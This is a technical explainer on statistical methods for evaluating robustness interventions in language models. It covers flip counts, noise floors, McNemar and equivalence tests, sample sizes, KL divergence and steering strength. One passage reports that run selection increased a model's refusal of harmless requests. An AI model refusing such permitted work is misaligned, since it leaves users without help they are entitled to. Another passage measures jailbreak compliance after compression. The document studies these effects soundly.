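| Restart of the vLLM engine, 16-bit weights | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of the vLLM engine, 8-bit weights | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of the vLLM engine, 4-bit weights | 20 | 22 |
| Different engine | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Eight requests processed together instead of one | 8 | 15 |
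| Different low-level routine for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| Compression to 8 bits, same engine | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Compression to 4 bits, same engine | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The largest floor is 22 choices, or 0.92%, which would be about 9 answers in 1,000 in the running example. Intervention A's 60 flips are well above that floor, but a restart could account for several of its 10 right-to-wrong flips.

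One repeat may not be enough to find the floor. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger 4-bit model a third time, it differed from the first instance on 22 choices and from the second on only 4. A tester who had compared only the second and third instances would have put the floor more than five times too low. Finding no changes doesn't prove the floor is zero either. With 0 changes in 2,400, the 95% interval extends to 0.15%, and with 0 in 1,000 it extends to 0.37%.

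Subtracting the floor from the observed flips doesn't give the intervention's effect. Compressing the 9-billion-parameter model to 8 bits changed 51 choices when both models ran on the same engine, but only 47 when the comparison also switched engines, because some changes cancelled. The evaluator should run both models on the same engine with the same settings, and report the floor alongside the result.

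Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, found no changes in 2,294 decisions when they altered the batch size or the order of the questions for a much smaller model on one machine. Slightly reducing numerical precision, from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, changed 0.2% of decisions on familiar kinds of question and 2.2% on unfamiliar ones. The model's confidence in its answers was much lower on the unfamiliar questions. If typos also lower confidence, the noise floor will be higher on perturbed inputs than on clean ones, so the evaluator needs to measure it on both.

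### Comparing a perturbation with a neutral edit

An evaluator also needs a similar baseline to claim that one particular perturbation disturbs the model. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed 14.1%. The difference is only about seven questions, so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender in particular.

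One proposal is to compare every targeted edit with a neutral paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. In a reanalysis that applied this comparison to an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect from the targeted edit than from the paraphrase. At the usual 5% level, about six tests would show such a difference by chance even if none of these factors mattered.

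However, two edits with equal flip rates can have different effects. A neutral edit may change answers in no consistent direction, while a hint shifts them towards one option. Yang and colleagues therefore test direction separately, and they did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

To measure the effect of a misleading hint, the evaluator can count how many answers move to the suggested option, then replace the hint with a neutral sentence of equal length and count how many move to that same option. If the counts are 120 and 20, the hint's content caused about 100 of the moves. An intervention that lowers the counts to 60 and 10 has halved both, so it may have made the model steadier in general without making it especially resistant to hints.

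### McNemar's test

If the flips are well above the noise floor, the next step is to check whether wrong-to-right flips outnumber right-to-wrong flips by more than the choice of questions could explain. *McNemar's test* does this using only the questions that flipped, because questions that both models answer correctly, or both answer wrongly, provide no evidence about which model is better.

If the two models were equally accurate on questions of this kind, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *c* wrong-to-right and *b* right-to-wrong flips, the difference *c* − *b* would typically be about √(*c* + *b*). The test squares the observed difference and divides it by the number of flips:

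statistic = (*c* − *b*)²/(*c* + *b*).

A McNemar statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Interventions A (50 repairs, 10 breakages) and B (170 repairs, 130 breakages) both gain a net 40 correct answers, but the evidence for A's gain is much stronger.

| | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical difference by chance | 7.7 answers | 17.3 answers |
| McNemar statistic | 26.7 | 5.3 |
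| Chance of a difference this large if the models were equal | less than 1 in a million | about 2% |
| 95% interval for the gain | 2.5 to 5.5 points | 0.6 to 7.4 points |

The interval comes from the same counts. With *N* questions, it is

(*c* − *b* ± 1.96 × √(*c* + *b* − (*c* − *b*)²/*N*))/*N*.

B's gain is statistically significant, but if its true flip rates match the observed ones, a new test with another 1,000 questions would show a significant gain only about 64% of the time.

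An evaluator who has only the two accuracy figures, 70% and 74%, cannot run this test. Treating the figures as results from two separate sets of questions gives an interval of 0.1 to 7.9 points for both interventions, which is much too wide for A. When there are few flips, an exact version of the test uses coin-toss probabilities directly. Eight repairs and two breakages, for example, are weak evidence of an improvement, because ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 11% of the time.

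Intervals for parts of the test set are wider because they are computed from fewer questions. For example, A repaired 31% of the errors caused by perturbation, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 39%.

### One trained copy is not the whole method

McNemar's test treats the modified model as fixed. A significant result shows that this particular copy is better than the base model, but training a second copy with the same method and a different random seed could give another result.

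Singh compared two popular methods of 4-bit compression, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh drew five different samples from the same collection and gave both methods the same sample each time. In five of eight combinations of model and test, changing only the sample reversed which method scored higher. On MMLU, accuracy varied 1.6 to 5.9 times as much between samples as the limited number of test questions would explain.

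The results of fine-tuning for robustness also depend on random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Suppose three training runs of one method gain 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 points. The average is 2.5 points, but with only three runs the 95% interval for the method's average gain is −1.2 to 6.2. Narrowing that interval much would take more training runs, not just more test questions.

A significant result doesn't show why the model changed. Kaya made six random changes to Llama-3.2-3B's weights, each as large as the change from 4-bit compression, and counted how often the model complied with 400 prompts designed to get around its refusals. The random changes shifted compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with an average of only −1.1 points. The 95% interval excluded zero for three of the six. The actual compression lowered compliance by 10.3 points, more than any of the random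 changes did.

A developer who tested only one of these random versions might have credited its effect to a deliberate design choice. Comparable controls for a robustness intervention would be steering with random vectors of the same size, or fine-tuning on clean text for the same number of steps, as Tao and colleagues did.

### Why finding no loss does not mean there is none

Developers usually hope for no difference on clean inputs. Suppose an intervention breaks 40 clean answers and repairs 30, so accuracy falls from 80% to 79%. The McNemar statistic is 1.4, far from significant, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.6. It therefore includes losses that could cancel much of the benefit on perturbed inputs. A smaller test set would make a loss even harder to detect.

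The same problem affects reports that an intervention doesn't help. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) tested five ways of cleaning up noisy prompts before they were answered by *diffusion language models*, which fill in a masked reply in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. None improved performance, and the paper concludes that robustness has to be built into the way these models generate text.

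Each condition in the study used 200 questions, so a difference of half a percentage point is one answer. If a cleaning step switched 10% of the answers between correct and incorrect, in either direction, the 95% interval would extend about 4.4 points either side of the measured change in accuracy. Averaging over three random seeds narrows this somewhat, but "no improvement" on a test of this size is still compatible with a gain of a few points.

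To show that a loss is small, the evaluator first declares a *margin*, the largest acceptable loss. A *no-worse-than test* then checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. With the usual 5% error rate, the modified model passes if the lower end of the 90% interval is above minus the margin. An *equivalence test* also requires the upper end to be below plus the margin. In the example with 40 breakages and 30 repairs, the 90% interval runs from −2.4 to +0.4 points, so the model passes both tests with a margin of 3 points and fails both with a margin of 2.

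For clean accuracy, the no-worse-than test is usually enough, because an improvement is not a problem. Neither test limits churn. If an intervention breaks 50 of a model's 1,000 answers and repairs another 50, the model passes both tests at a margin of 2 points, although 10% of its answers have changed between right and wrong.

Kaya used an equivalence margin of 5 points in the experiment with prefilled replies. With the automatic judge's labels, the 90% interval for 4-bit Llama was −3.0 to +3.0 points, so the model passed the equivalence test. With human labels for a smaller sample, the interval was −9.1 to +10.7 points. This difference was also non-significant, but the interval was too wide to provide much evidence about equivalence.

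The margin for loss of clean accuracy should depend on how people will use the model. Suppose 10% of real questions contain perturbations and the intervention raises accuracy on those by 4 points. Its benefit over all questions is 0.4 points, which a 0.44-point loss on the clean questions would cancel. A model could therefore pass a no-worse-than test with a 2-point margin and still answer fewer of its users' questions correctly.

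### How many questions the tests need

Singh gives a formula for planning such a test. If the two models are equally accurate, the standard error of the accuracy change over *n* questions is √(churn/*n*). To pass a no-worse-than test at the 5% level, the result must be at least 1.6449 standard errors above minus the margin *m*. To succeed 80% of the time, the test needs another 0.8416 standard errors of room, so

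*n* = (1.6449 + 0.8416)² × churn/*m*² = 6.18 × churn/*m*².

Singh presents this as the number of questions needed for an equivalence test with an 80% chance of success, but those constants give only about 60%. The test fails if the result is too low or too high, and with this many questions each happens 20% of the time. For an 80% chance of success, each can happen only 10% of the time, so 0.8416 must be replaced with 1.2816. The factor becomes 8.56, and the test needs 39% more questions.

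| Churn | No worse, 2-point margin | Equivalent, 2-point margin | No worse, 1-point margin | Equivalent, 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 928 | 1,285 | 3,710 | 5,139 |
| 12% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 7,420 | 10,277 |
| 30% | 4,637 | 6,423 | 18,548 | 25,692 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. For the 0.44-point margin above, testing a model with 6% churn would take nearly 19,000. All these figures assume that the true difference is zero. If the intervention actually lowers accuracy by 1 point and the margin is 2 points, the true difference is only 1 point from the margin, so a no-worse-than test needs about four times as many questions as the table gives.

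A harder test can need fewer questions. In the public results that Singh collected, compressed models typically had a churn of 4.8% on GPQA, a very hard science test, and 14.0% on the easier MMLU. For a 2-point margin, the formula gives 749 questions for GPQA and 2,164 for MMLU. These churn figures come from compression, so a developer testing a robustness intervention should first measure its churn in a small trial.

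Most of the comparisons in that collection were too small to establish either equivalence or a difference. This was true for about 70% of the community-made copies and 78% of one vendor's releases. Only 4.9% of the community-made copies and 17.2% of the vendor's releases passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, while 26.5% and 6.1% showed a significant difference.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent or nearly equivalent to its original. The claims came from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documents. None had a margin declared in advance, and ten were stated without a number, using only words such as "negligible". None came with question-by-question results for the tests behind it, and five came with too little information to assess whether the evaluation was large enough.

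Ten of the other 11 had enough questions for a 2-point margin, according to the formula. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which had 1,838 questions but needed 2,010. That requirement assumes a churn of 13%, because the paper doesn't report one. If churn were below about 11.9%, 1,838 questions would be enough.

Using the correct factor for an equivalence test raises that requirement to 2,784. Any other claim that cleared its original threshold by less than 39% would also miss the corrected one. If the claims mean only that the compressed model is no worse, the original thresholds still apply. The audit doesn't show that any of the claims is false. Nobody has done a similar audit of claims that robustness training leaves clean accuracy intact.

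### Several versions of one question

Evaluators often test several typos or rewordings of each question. Suppose the 1,000 perturbed inputs are five versions each of 200 questions. If A repairs one version of a question, it probably repairs some of the others too, so the 1,000 answers contain less information than answers to 1,000 separate questions.

In the extreme case, where all five versions of a question always flip together, A's 50 repairs come from 10 questions and its 10 breakages from 2. Counting questions instead of versions lowers the McNemar statistic from 26.7 to 5.3.

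Real cases usually fall in between. If the results for two versions of the same question have a correlation ρ, then *k* versions of each question give about as much information as

number of answers/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

separate questions. With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers are worth about 333. Adding more versions of the same 200 questions could never raise this above 400, so new questions are more valuable than new typos.

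The *bootstrap* accounts for this without an estimate of the correlation. A program draws 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all five versions of each. It then recalculates the gain. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual versions instead of questions would make the interval too narrow. Gupta and colleagues resampled questions this way when they tested many wordings and positions of a hint on each question, and Kaya did the same for a test with several rewrites per request.

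### Many strengths tried on one test set

Steering has an adjustable strength, and fine-tuning has a learning rate and a number of steps. If a developer tries 20 settings on the test set and reports the best, the result will be too favourable. If no setting has any effect and the results are independent, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one setting shows a significant gain. Neighbouring strengths usually give similar results, which lowers this chance, but the best result will still be too favourable.

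The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of questions and test it once on another, because an effect selected for its size tends to shrink when it is measured again. In Kaya's first set of 200 prompts, compression lowered one model's compliance by 14.5 points and raised another's by 10.0. On 400 new prompts, the effects were −10.3 and +3.8 points, and the second was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

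If a report includes several tests, *Holm's correction* limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first product that is not below 0.05. In one of Kaya's comparisons, this raised a p-value from 0.047 to 0.14.

### Intervals for KL divergence

Testing whether the KL divergence between two models is above zero is pointless, because any difference in their probabilities makes it positive. A better baseline is the KL divergence between two runs of the base model, which is zero only if the setup reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a measurement by Lu and Ni of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per sequence when only the order of the calculations changed. Over a 200-token answer, that would be about 0.001 nats per token.

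The bootstrap also works for an average KL. The evaluator calculates one value per question and resamples the questions. In the earlier example, where 60 of 1,000 questions shift by 0.5 nats, the average of 0.030 nats has a 95% interval of about 0.023 to 0.037.

This method can miss rare, large shifts. If only one prompt in a thousand shifts, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such prompts, and the bootstrap then gives an interval of exactly zero to zero.

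Yang and colleagues compare two conditions, such as a targeted edit and a neutral one, by subtracting one condition's KL divergence from the other's for each question and testing whether the average difference is above zero. They found this far more sensitive than comparing flip rates, so a statistically significant difference in KL may be too small to matter to users.

### Measurement errors larger than the effect

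All these intervals assume that the evaluator has recorded the model's answers correctly. Recording errors can change the results more than an intervention does, and adding questions won't reduce them.

Changing the answer-extraction rule raised Singh's accuracy figure by 33 points, but that is an extreme case. A small follow-up with one model tried five changes to the test software. Each change switched answers between correct and incorrect on 0.84 to 1.59 times as many questions as compression typically did.

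An error in extracting answers can look like a gain in robustness. Suppose the base model replies to a garbled question by first discussing what the user meant, and the extraction rule picks up the wrong letter from that discussion. If fine-tuning teaches the model to reply with a single letter, measured accuracy on perturbed inputs rises even if the model's choices stay the same. The evaluator should read replies from all four runs, not just the flipped answers.

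Reading the answer from the first token's probabilities avoids having to extract it from the written text, but Gupta and colleagues found that, for up to a fifth of prompts, this answer differed from the one the model then wrote. If users see written answers, the evaluator should compare the two methods on a sample from both models.

Automatic judges also make mistakes. In Kaya's experiment, the 4-bit Qwen model's increase in harmful replies was 6.2 points when measured with the automatic judge and 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4) when measured with human labels. The judge missed many replies that had begun to comply when they reached the length limit. Both methods showed an increase, but the estimate from human labels was about three times as large.

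The last problem is that a developer may evaluate a different model from the one people will use. Developers often fine-tune by training an adapter, then merge it into the original weights so that the model runs faster. Results measured before the merge may not hold afterwards, because rounding can erase part of a small change. In *bfloat16*, a common 16-bit format, each weight keeps only two or three significant digits. Gupta and colleagues merged 51 adapters into weights in this format, and the results of 48 changed by more than a tolerance they had set beforehand.

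## How should the measures be reported together?

Three existing proposals each cover part of what a report on a robustness intervention needs. Singh and Felicio wrote theirs for compressed models, and Irpan and colleagues used theirs to choose between training runs.

### Existing proposals

Singh asks anyone who claims that two models perform equally well to report five things:

1. the margin, declared before the evaluation
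2. the result of a paired equivalence test at that margin
3. churn beside the net accuracy change
4. the number of questions used beside the number required
5. each model's result on every question

Singh applies the list to two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B, compressed by different methods and tested on 1,000 GSM8K questions. A conventional report would give only their average scores, 74.28% and 73.70%. Singh adds that 9.12% of answers are right in the first copy and wrong in the second, while 8.54% are the reverse. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.24 to +1.34 points. Singh's formula requires 2,730 questions for a 2-point margin, or about 3,780 with the corrected factor for an equivalence test. All these figures come from the run that produced the two scores. However, Singh leaves out the result of the equivalence test, which is the second item on the list.

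Singh says the list suits any two similar models. It works well for clean inputs, where developers hope little has changed. On perturbed inputs, passing an equivalence test would mean the intervention had achieved little. The list also doesn't include KL divergence or separate errors that the perturbation caused from errors that the base model makes anyway.

The fifth item matters more for robustness than for compression. In public leaderboard data, Singh found pairs of models that had answered different questions, so their scores did not allow a paired comparison. Singh therefore kept a question only if a digital fingerprint of the full prompt was identical in both runs. Software that draws new random typos for every run would also give the two models different prompts. Publishing the fingerprints with the answers lets others check that the prompts matched, and the file for a few thousand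 questions is only a few megabytes.

Readers can also use question-by-question results to compare two interventions with each other. Interventions A and B from the running example both answer 740 perturbed questions correctly, but their flip counts imply that one is right and the other wrong on at least 240 questions.

Felicio advises anyone who can run both models to count the changed answers, recommends total variation for comparing results from different texts or base models, and considers KL reliable for ranking several versions of one model on one text. Clean and perturbed questions are different texts, so total variation is the safer measure for comparing results on them, although Felicio did not test it on fine-tuned models.

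This advice covers distance but not capability. It does include the useful precaution of computing output scores in 32 bits, which avoids most exact ties between a model's top two tokens. With 16-bit scores, the top two tokens were exactly tied at typically 1.2% of positions. Such ties could account for many of the changes when an intervention flips only 2% of clean answers.

Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method, so they needed one number per training run to rank the runs. They used the harmonic mean of resistance and retained accuracy on validation data, which they call F1, and then reported the two parts separately on test data. The results for Gemma 2 2B show why the separate figures are needed.

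| Gemma 2 2B | Avoids the wrong suggestion | Accuracy without a hint | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.9% | 61.0% | 0.543 |
| Activation consistency training | 64.0% | 58.6% | 0.612 |
| Bias-augmented consistency training | 61.7% | 61.6% | 0.616 |

The two trained models have almost the same F1, but the first lost 2.4 points of accuracy and the second gained 0.6. F1 also doesn't include the flip counts.

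### A report for both kinds of input

The layout below combines these proposals with the repaired share, the noise floor and a breakdown by type of perturbation. This combination is new, and no published standard requires it. In the example, half of the perturbed questions contain typos and half contain misleading hints. All the numbers are invented.

| Inputs | Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
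| Perturbed | Wrong-to-right flips | 50 | 170 |
| Perturbed | Right-to-wrong flips | 10 | 130 |
| Perturbed | Net accuracy change, in points (95% interval) | +4.0 (2.5 to 5.5) | +4.0 (0.6 to 7.4) |
| Perturbed | Share of the 130 perturbation-caused errors repaired (95% interval) | 31% (23% to 39%) | 58% (49% to 66%) |
| Perturbed | Net change on the 500 questions with typos | +5.2 (3.0 to 7.4) | +18.0 (13.5 to 22.5) |
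| Perturbed | Net change on the 500 questions with hints | +2.8 (0.8 to 4.8) | −10.0 (−14.7 to −5.3) |
| Perturbed | Noise floor: answers that change when the base model runs twice | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Clean | Wrong-to-right flips | 8 | 60 |
| Clean | Right-to-wrong flips | 12 | 70 |
| Clean | Net accuracy change, in points (one-sided 95% lower bound) | −0.4 (−1.1) | −1.0 (−2.9) |
| Clean | No worse than the base model by more than 2 points? | Yes | Not shown |
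| Clean | KL(base‖modified), average | 0.01 nats | 0.15 nats |
| Clean | KL(base‖modified), 95th and 99th percentiles | 0.04 and 0.12 nats | 0.70 and 1.60 nats |
| Clean | Noise floor: answers that change when the base model runs twice | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Interventions A and B have the same net gain on perturbed inputs, but their clean results differ. A's data rule out a clean accuracy loss of more than 2 points, while B's are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points. B may still be no worse than the base model on clean inputs, since the difference between its 60 repairs and 70 breakages could easily be chance.

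B's losses come mainly from hints, so it may still be the better choice for a service whose users make typos but offer no hints. By the measured changes, B gives more correct answers than A when more than about 4.5% of inputs contain typos. If B's true loss on clean inputs were 2.9 points and A's stayed at 0.4, the threshold would be about 16%.

Such differences between types are likely. As *perturber* explains, a typo can split a familiar word into unusual tokens, whereas a confusable word, such as "their" for "there", is a valid word that the model may process as the intended one. An intervention that helps with the first problem may not help with the second. The advantage of Jung and colleagues' steering method over the best alternative also varied by type. On one model and one set of physics questions, the method's combined score was 0.5 points higher for shifted exposure and 5.1 points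 higher for repeated JPEG compression.

The KL rows need a note on how the divergence was computed. In this table, it is computed over the whole vocabulary at the answer letter, on the same 1,000 clean questions used to count flips. Dutta and colleagues average over every token of every answer option, including the wrong ones, so their values would not be comparable with those in the table, even for the same two models.

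A report should also state how the evaluator chose the perturbations, which decoding method and software the evaluator used, and how many times the developers repeated the training. If users' hints can be right, the breakdown needs another row for correct hints. On multiple-choice tests, the number of changes from one wrong answer to another is also worth adding. In Singh's example, 28.7% of answers differed between the two copies but 17.7% changed between right and wrong, so the remaining 11% were changes between wrong answers.

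### What the main combinations suggest

Some combinations of results have several possible causes, and readers can't tell which is right from the report alone. The table lists likely causes and a check that would help distinguish them.

| Result | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Large net gain on perturbed inputs, high clean KL | The intervention changed the model broadly, or it changed only the wording or format of answers | Read the clean prompts with the highest KL, then test other abilities |
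| Low clean KL, many right-to-wrong flips on clean inputs | Many answers had small margins, or the KL and the answers come from different tokens | Look up the base model's margins on the flipped questions |
| Net change near zero, high churn | The intervention disturbed close decisions at random, or it helped with one perturbation and did harm with another | Split the flips by type, then compare with a random change of the same size |
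| Net gain on perturbed inputs, low repaired share | The extra training improved the model in general | Train a control on clean text for the same number of steps |
| High repaired share, many right-to-wrong flips on perturbed inputs | The model favours one answer letter, or it now ignores part of the input | Count the letters, shuffle the options, and test changes that should alter the answer |
| Smaller gap between clean and perturbed accuracy, few repairs | Clean accuracy fell | Count the right-to-wrong flips on clean inputs |

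Before any of these checks, the evaluator should rule out errors in extracting answers and compare the flips with the noise floor, because extraction errors or noise could produce several of these patterns.

Small margins can produce the second row's combination of many flips and a low KL. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 clean questions shift as in the earlier example, with the top two probabilities going from 0.42 and 0.40 to 0.40 and 0.42, and the rest don't shift. The model changes 100 answers, but the average KL is only 0.0001 nats. If the base model was close to guessing on those questions, the flips may do users little harm. If its margins were large, the flips and the low KL can't both be correct for the same probabilities, and the evaluator should look for a measurement error.

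### How strong should the intervention be?

Stronger steering can lower accuracy. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that a small Llama model's accuracy on two reasoning tests first rose with steering strength, then fell at the strongest setting.

*Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), a paper on steering code models towards secure encryption functions, reports a similar result. In four of five models, doubling a moderate steering strength lowered the share of programs that were both secure and valid.

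Suppose A is a steering method whose developers tried four steering strengths on 500 clean questions and their perturbed versions, none of which appear in the final test.

| Strength | Net change, perturbed | Net change, clean | Average clean KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.0 points | 0.0 points | 0.003 nats |
| 1.0 | +4.8 points | −0.2 points | 0.010 nats |
| 1.5 | +5.4 points | −1.4 points | 0.023 nats |
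| 2.0 | +3.6 points | −4.8 points | 0.110 nats |

The developers can plot these results as one point per strength, with the perturbed gain on the vertical axis and the clean loss on the horizontal axis. A second plot replaces clean loss with clean KL. The developers can rule out strength 2.0 because strength 1.0 has a larger gain, a smaller loss and a lower KL. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 raises accuracy by 0.6 points on perturbed inputs and lowers it by 1.2 points on clean ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than two thirds of real inputs are perturbed.

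KL is useful here because small changes in accuracy are noisy. The clean results at strengths 0.5 and 1.0 differ by one question out of 500. KL uses the probabilities on every question, so it can show the model moving steadily away from the base before enough answers flip to show a drop in accuracy.

A high KL can rule out a steering setting, but a low KL doesn't show that the steering worked. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tested whether steering could make a model produce a chosen answer. All seven successes had a KL below 12, but so did 12 failures, though the scoring had wrongly counted some correct outputs among those failures. Seven successes are too few to establish a general cutoff, and a KL of 12 is far above the values in the table, so developers of a robustness intervention would have to find their own limit.

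One way to choose the steering strength is to set a target for the gain and take the smallest strength that reaches it. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) does this for an image generator, with a target for the average quality score. There, the smallest sufficient strength also gives the lowest KL from the base model, weighted by the steered model's probabilities, among all distributions that meet the target. The proof depends on the particular way the method raises the probability of high-scoring images, so it doesn't apply to adding a vector to a language model's activations.

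Another way is to cap the number of correct answers lost before comparing gains. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a system that lets a model decline to answer questions about images. The system uses a separate set of images to set the threshold for declining, based on how many originally correct answers would be lost. The paper builds on research that capped the negative flip rate of model updates at zero or a small constant. For a robustness intervention, developers could allow at most 20 right-to-wrong flips per 1,000 clean questions and choose the strength with the largest gain on perturbed questions within that limit. A cap of zero would be impractical if rerunning the base model changes three answers in 1,000.

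Such limits can mean giving up the highest score. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) rejected the best-scoring steering strength in some settings because the model did worse in checks for side effects.

After choosing strength 1.0, the developers test it once on the 1,000 test questions and report those results. The gain is 4.0 points, less than the 4.8 that led them to choose it. The two sets must contain different questions, since new typos in the same questions would not give an independent test.

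Jung and colleagues kept their final test separate in this way, but they chose a strength for each combination of model and type of image alteration. Developers could match the strength to the alteration in a deployed system only if they knew which alteration to expect. Otherwise, they should choose one strength using a realistic mix of alterations and still report the results for each type.

### A single score or separate numbers?

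A combined score makes it practical to rank dozens of training runs, and a harmonic mean exposes some obvious failures. But the formula fixes how much accuracy a model can lose for a given gain in resistance without lowering its score. With resistance *r* and accuracy *a*, a one-point gain in resistance offsets a loss of about (*a*/*r*)² points in accuracy. For the untrained Gemma 2 2B, that is about 1.6 points, and it falls to 1 point once resistance and accuracy are equal. Nothing about users' needs justifies this change in the exchange rate.

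In their jailbreak experiments, for example, Irpan and colleagues attribute part of Gemini's increased refusal of harmless requests to selecting runs by F1, since some other settings improved safety less but also reduced helpfulness less. A developer who had set a minimum for helpfulness could have chosen one of those settings.

Jung and colleagues' combined score, the harmonic mean of their recovery and preservation rates, has a different problem. The unmodified model recovers nothing by definition, so its score is always zero. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on medical images with altered brightness and contrast:

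| Method | Keeps answer, unaltered | Keeps answer, altered | Recovers answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| VTI, an earlier steering method | 45.8% | 47.4% | 39.3% | 43.9 |
| LEAD, a decoding method | 85.4% | 81.1% | 45.5% | 65.2 |
| Jung and colleagues' steering | 79.7% | 84.2% | 54.5% | 70.1 |

VTI changes more than half of the answers on unaltered images, yet it scores far higher than no intervention. The method with the highest score changes 20.3% of those answers, compared with 14.6% for LEAD. Someone who uses mostly unaltered images and wants the model's answers to stay the same might prefer LEAD or no intervention. Jung and colleagues publish all three rates, so readers can make that choice themselves.

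Ratios can also be misleading. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) defines a score that divides the average KL by the size of the steering effect. If the effect grows in proportion to steering strength and KL grows with the square of the strength, halving the strength halves the score. Weaker steering would then always get a better score, even when it is too weak to correct any answers.

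Combined scores are best for narrowing down a long list of settings. The final report should give each measure separately, and any overall score in it should use weights that the evaluator has stated and can justify.

### When the two kinds of flip have different costs

One defensible score weights flips by their cost and inputs by how often they occur. As before, let *k* be the number of repairs needed to make up for one new error. If a share *q* of real inputs is perturbed, the value per input is

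*q* × (wrong-to-right rate − *k* × right-to-wrong rate, perturbed) + (1 − *q*) × (wrong-to-right rate − *k* × right-to-wrong rate, clean).

Suppose that 20% of inputs contain typos at the service whose users make typos but offer no hints. On the 500 test questions with typos, A repaired 30 answers and broke 4, while B repaired 120 and broke 30. Combining these results with the clean results gives the following totals for 10,000 real inputs.

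| For 10,000 inputs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers repaired | 184 | 960 |
| Answers broken | 112 | 680 |
| Value if *k* = 1 | +72 | +280 |
| Value if *k* = 1.5 | +16 | −60 |
| Value if *k* = 2 | −40 | −400 |

If both kinds of flip matter equally, B is clearly better. If a new error counts as much as 1.5 repairs, A is better and B does more harm than good. If a new error counts as much as two repairs, the service should use neither.

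People may disagree about *k*, so reporting the values at which the best choice changes is more useful than picking one value. B is best when *k* is below about 1.37, A is best from there to about 1.64, and leaving the model unchanged is best above that. These thresholds depend on flip counts from a limited number of questions, so recalculating them on bootstrap samples would show whether the narrow range that favours A is reliable.
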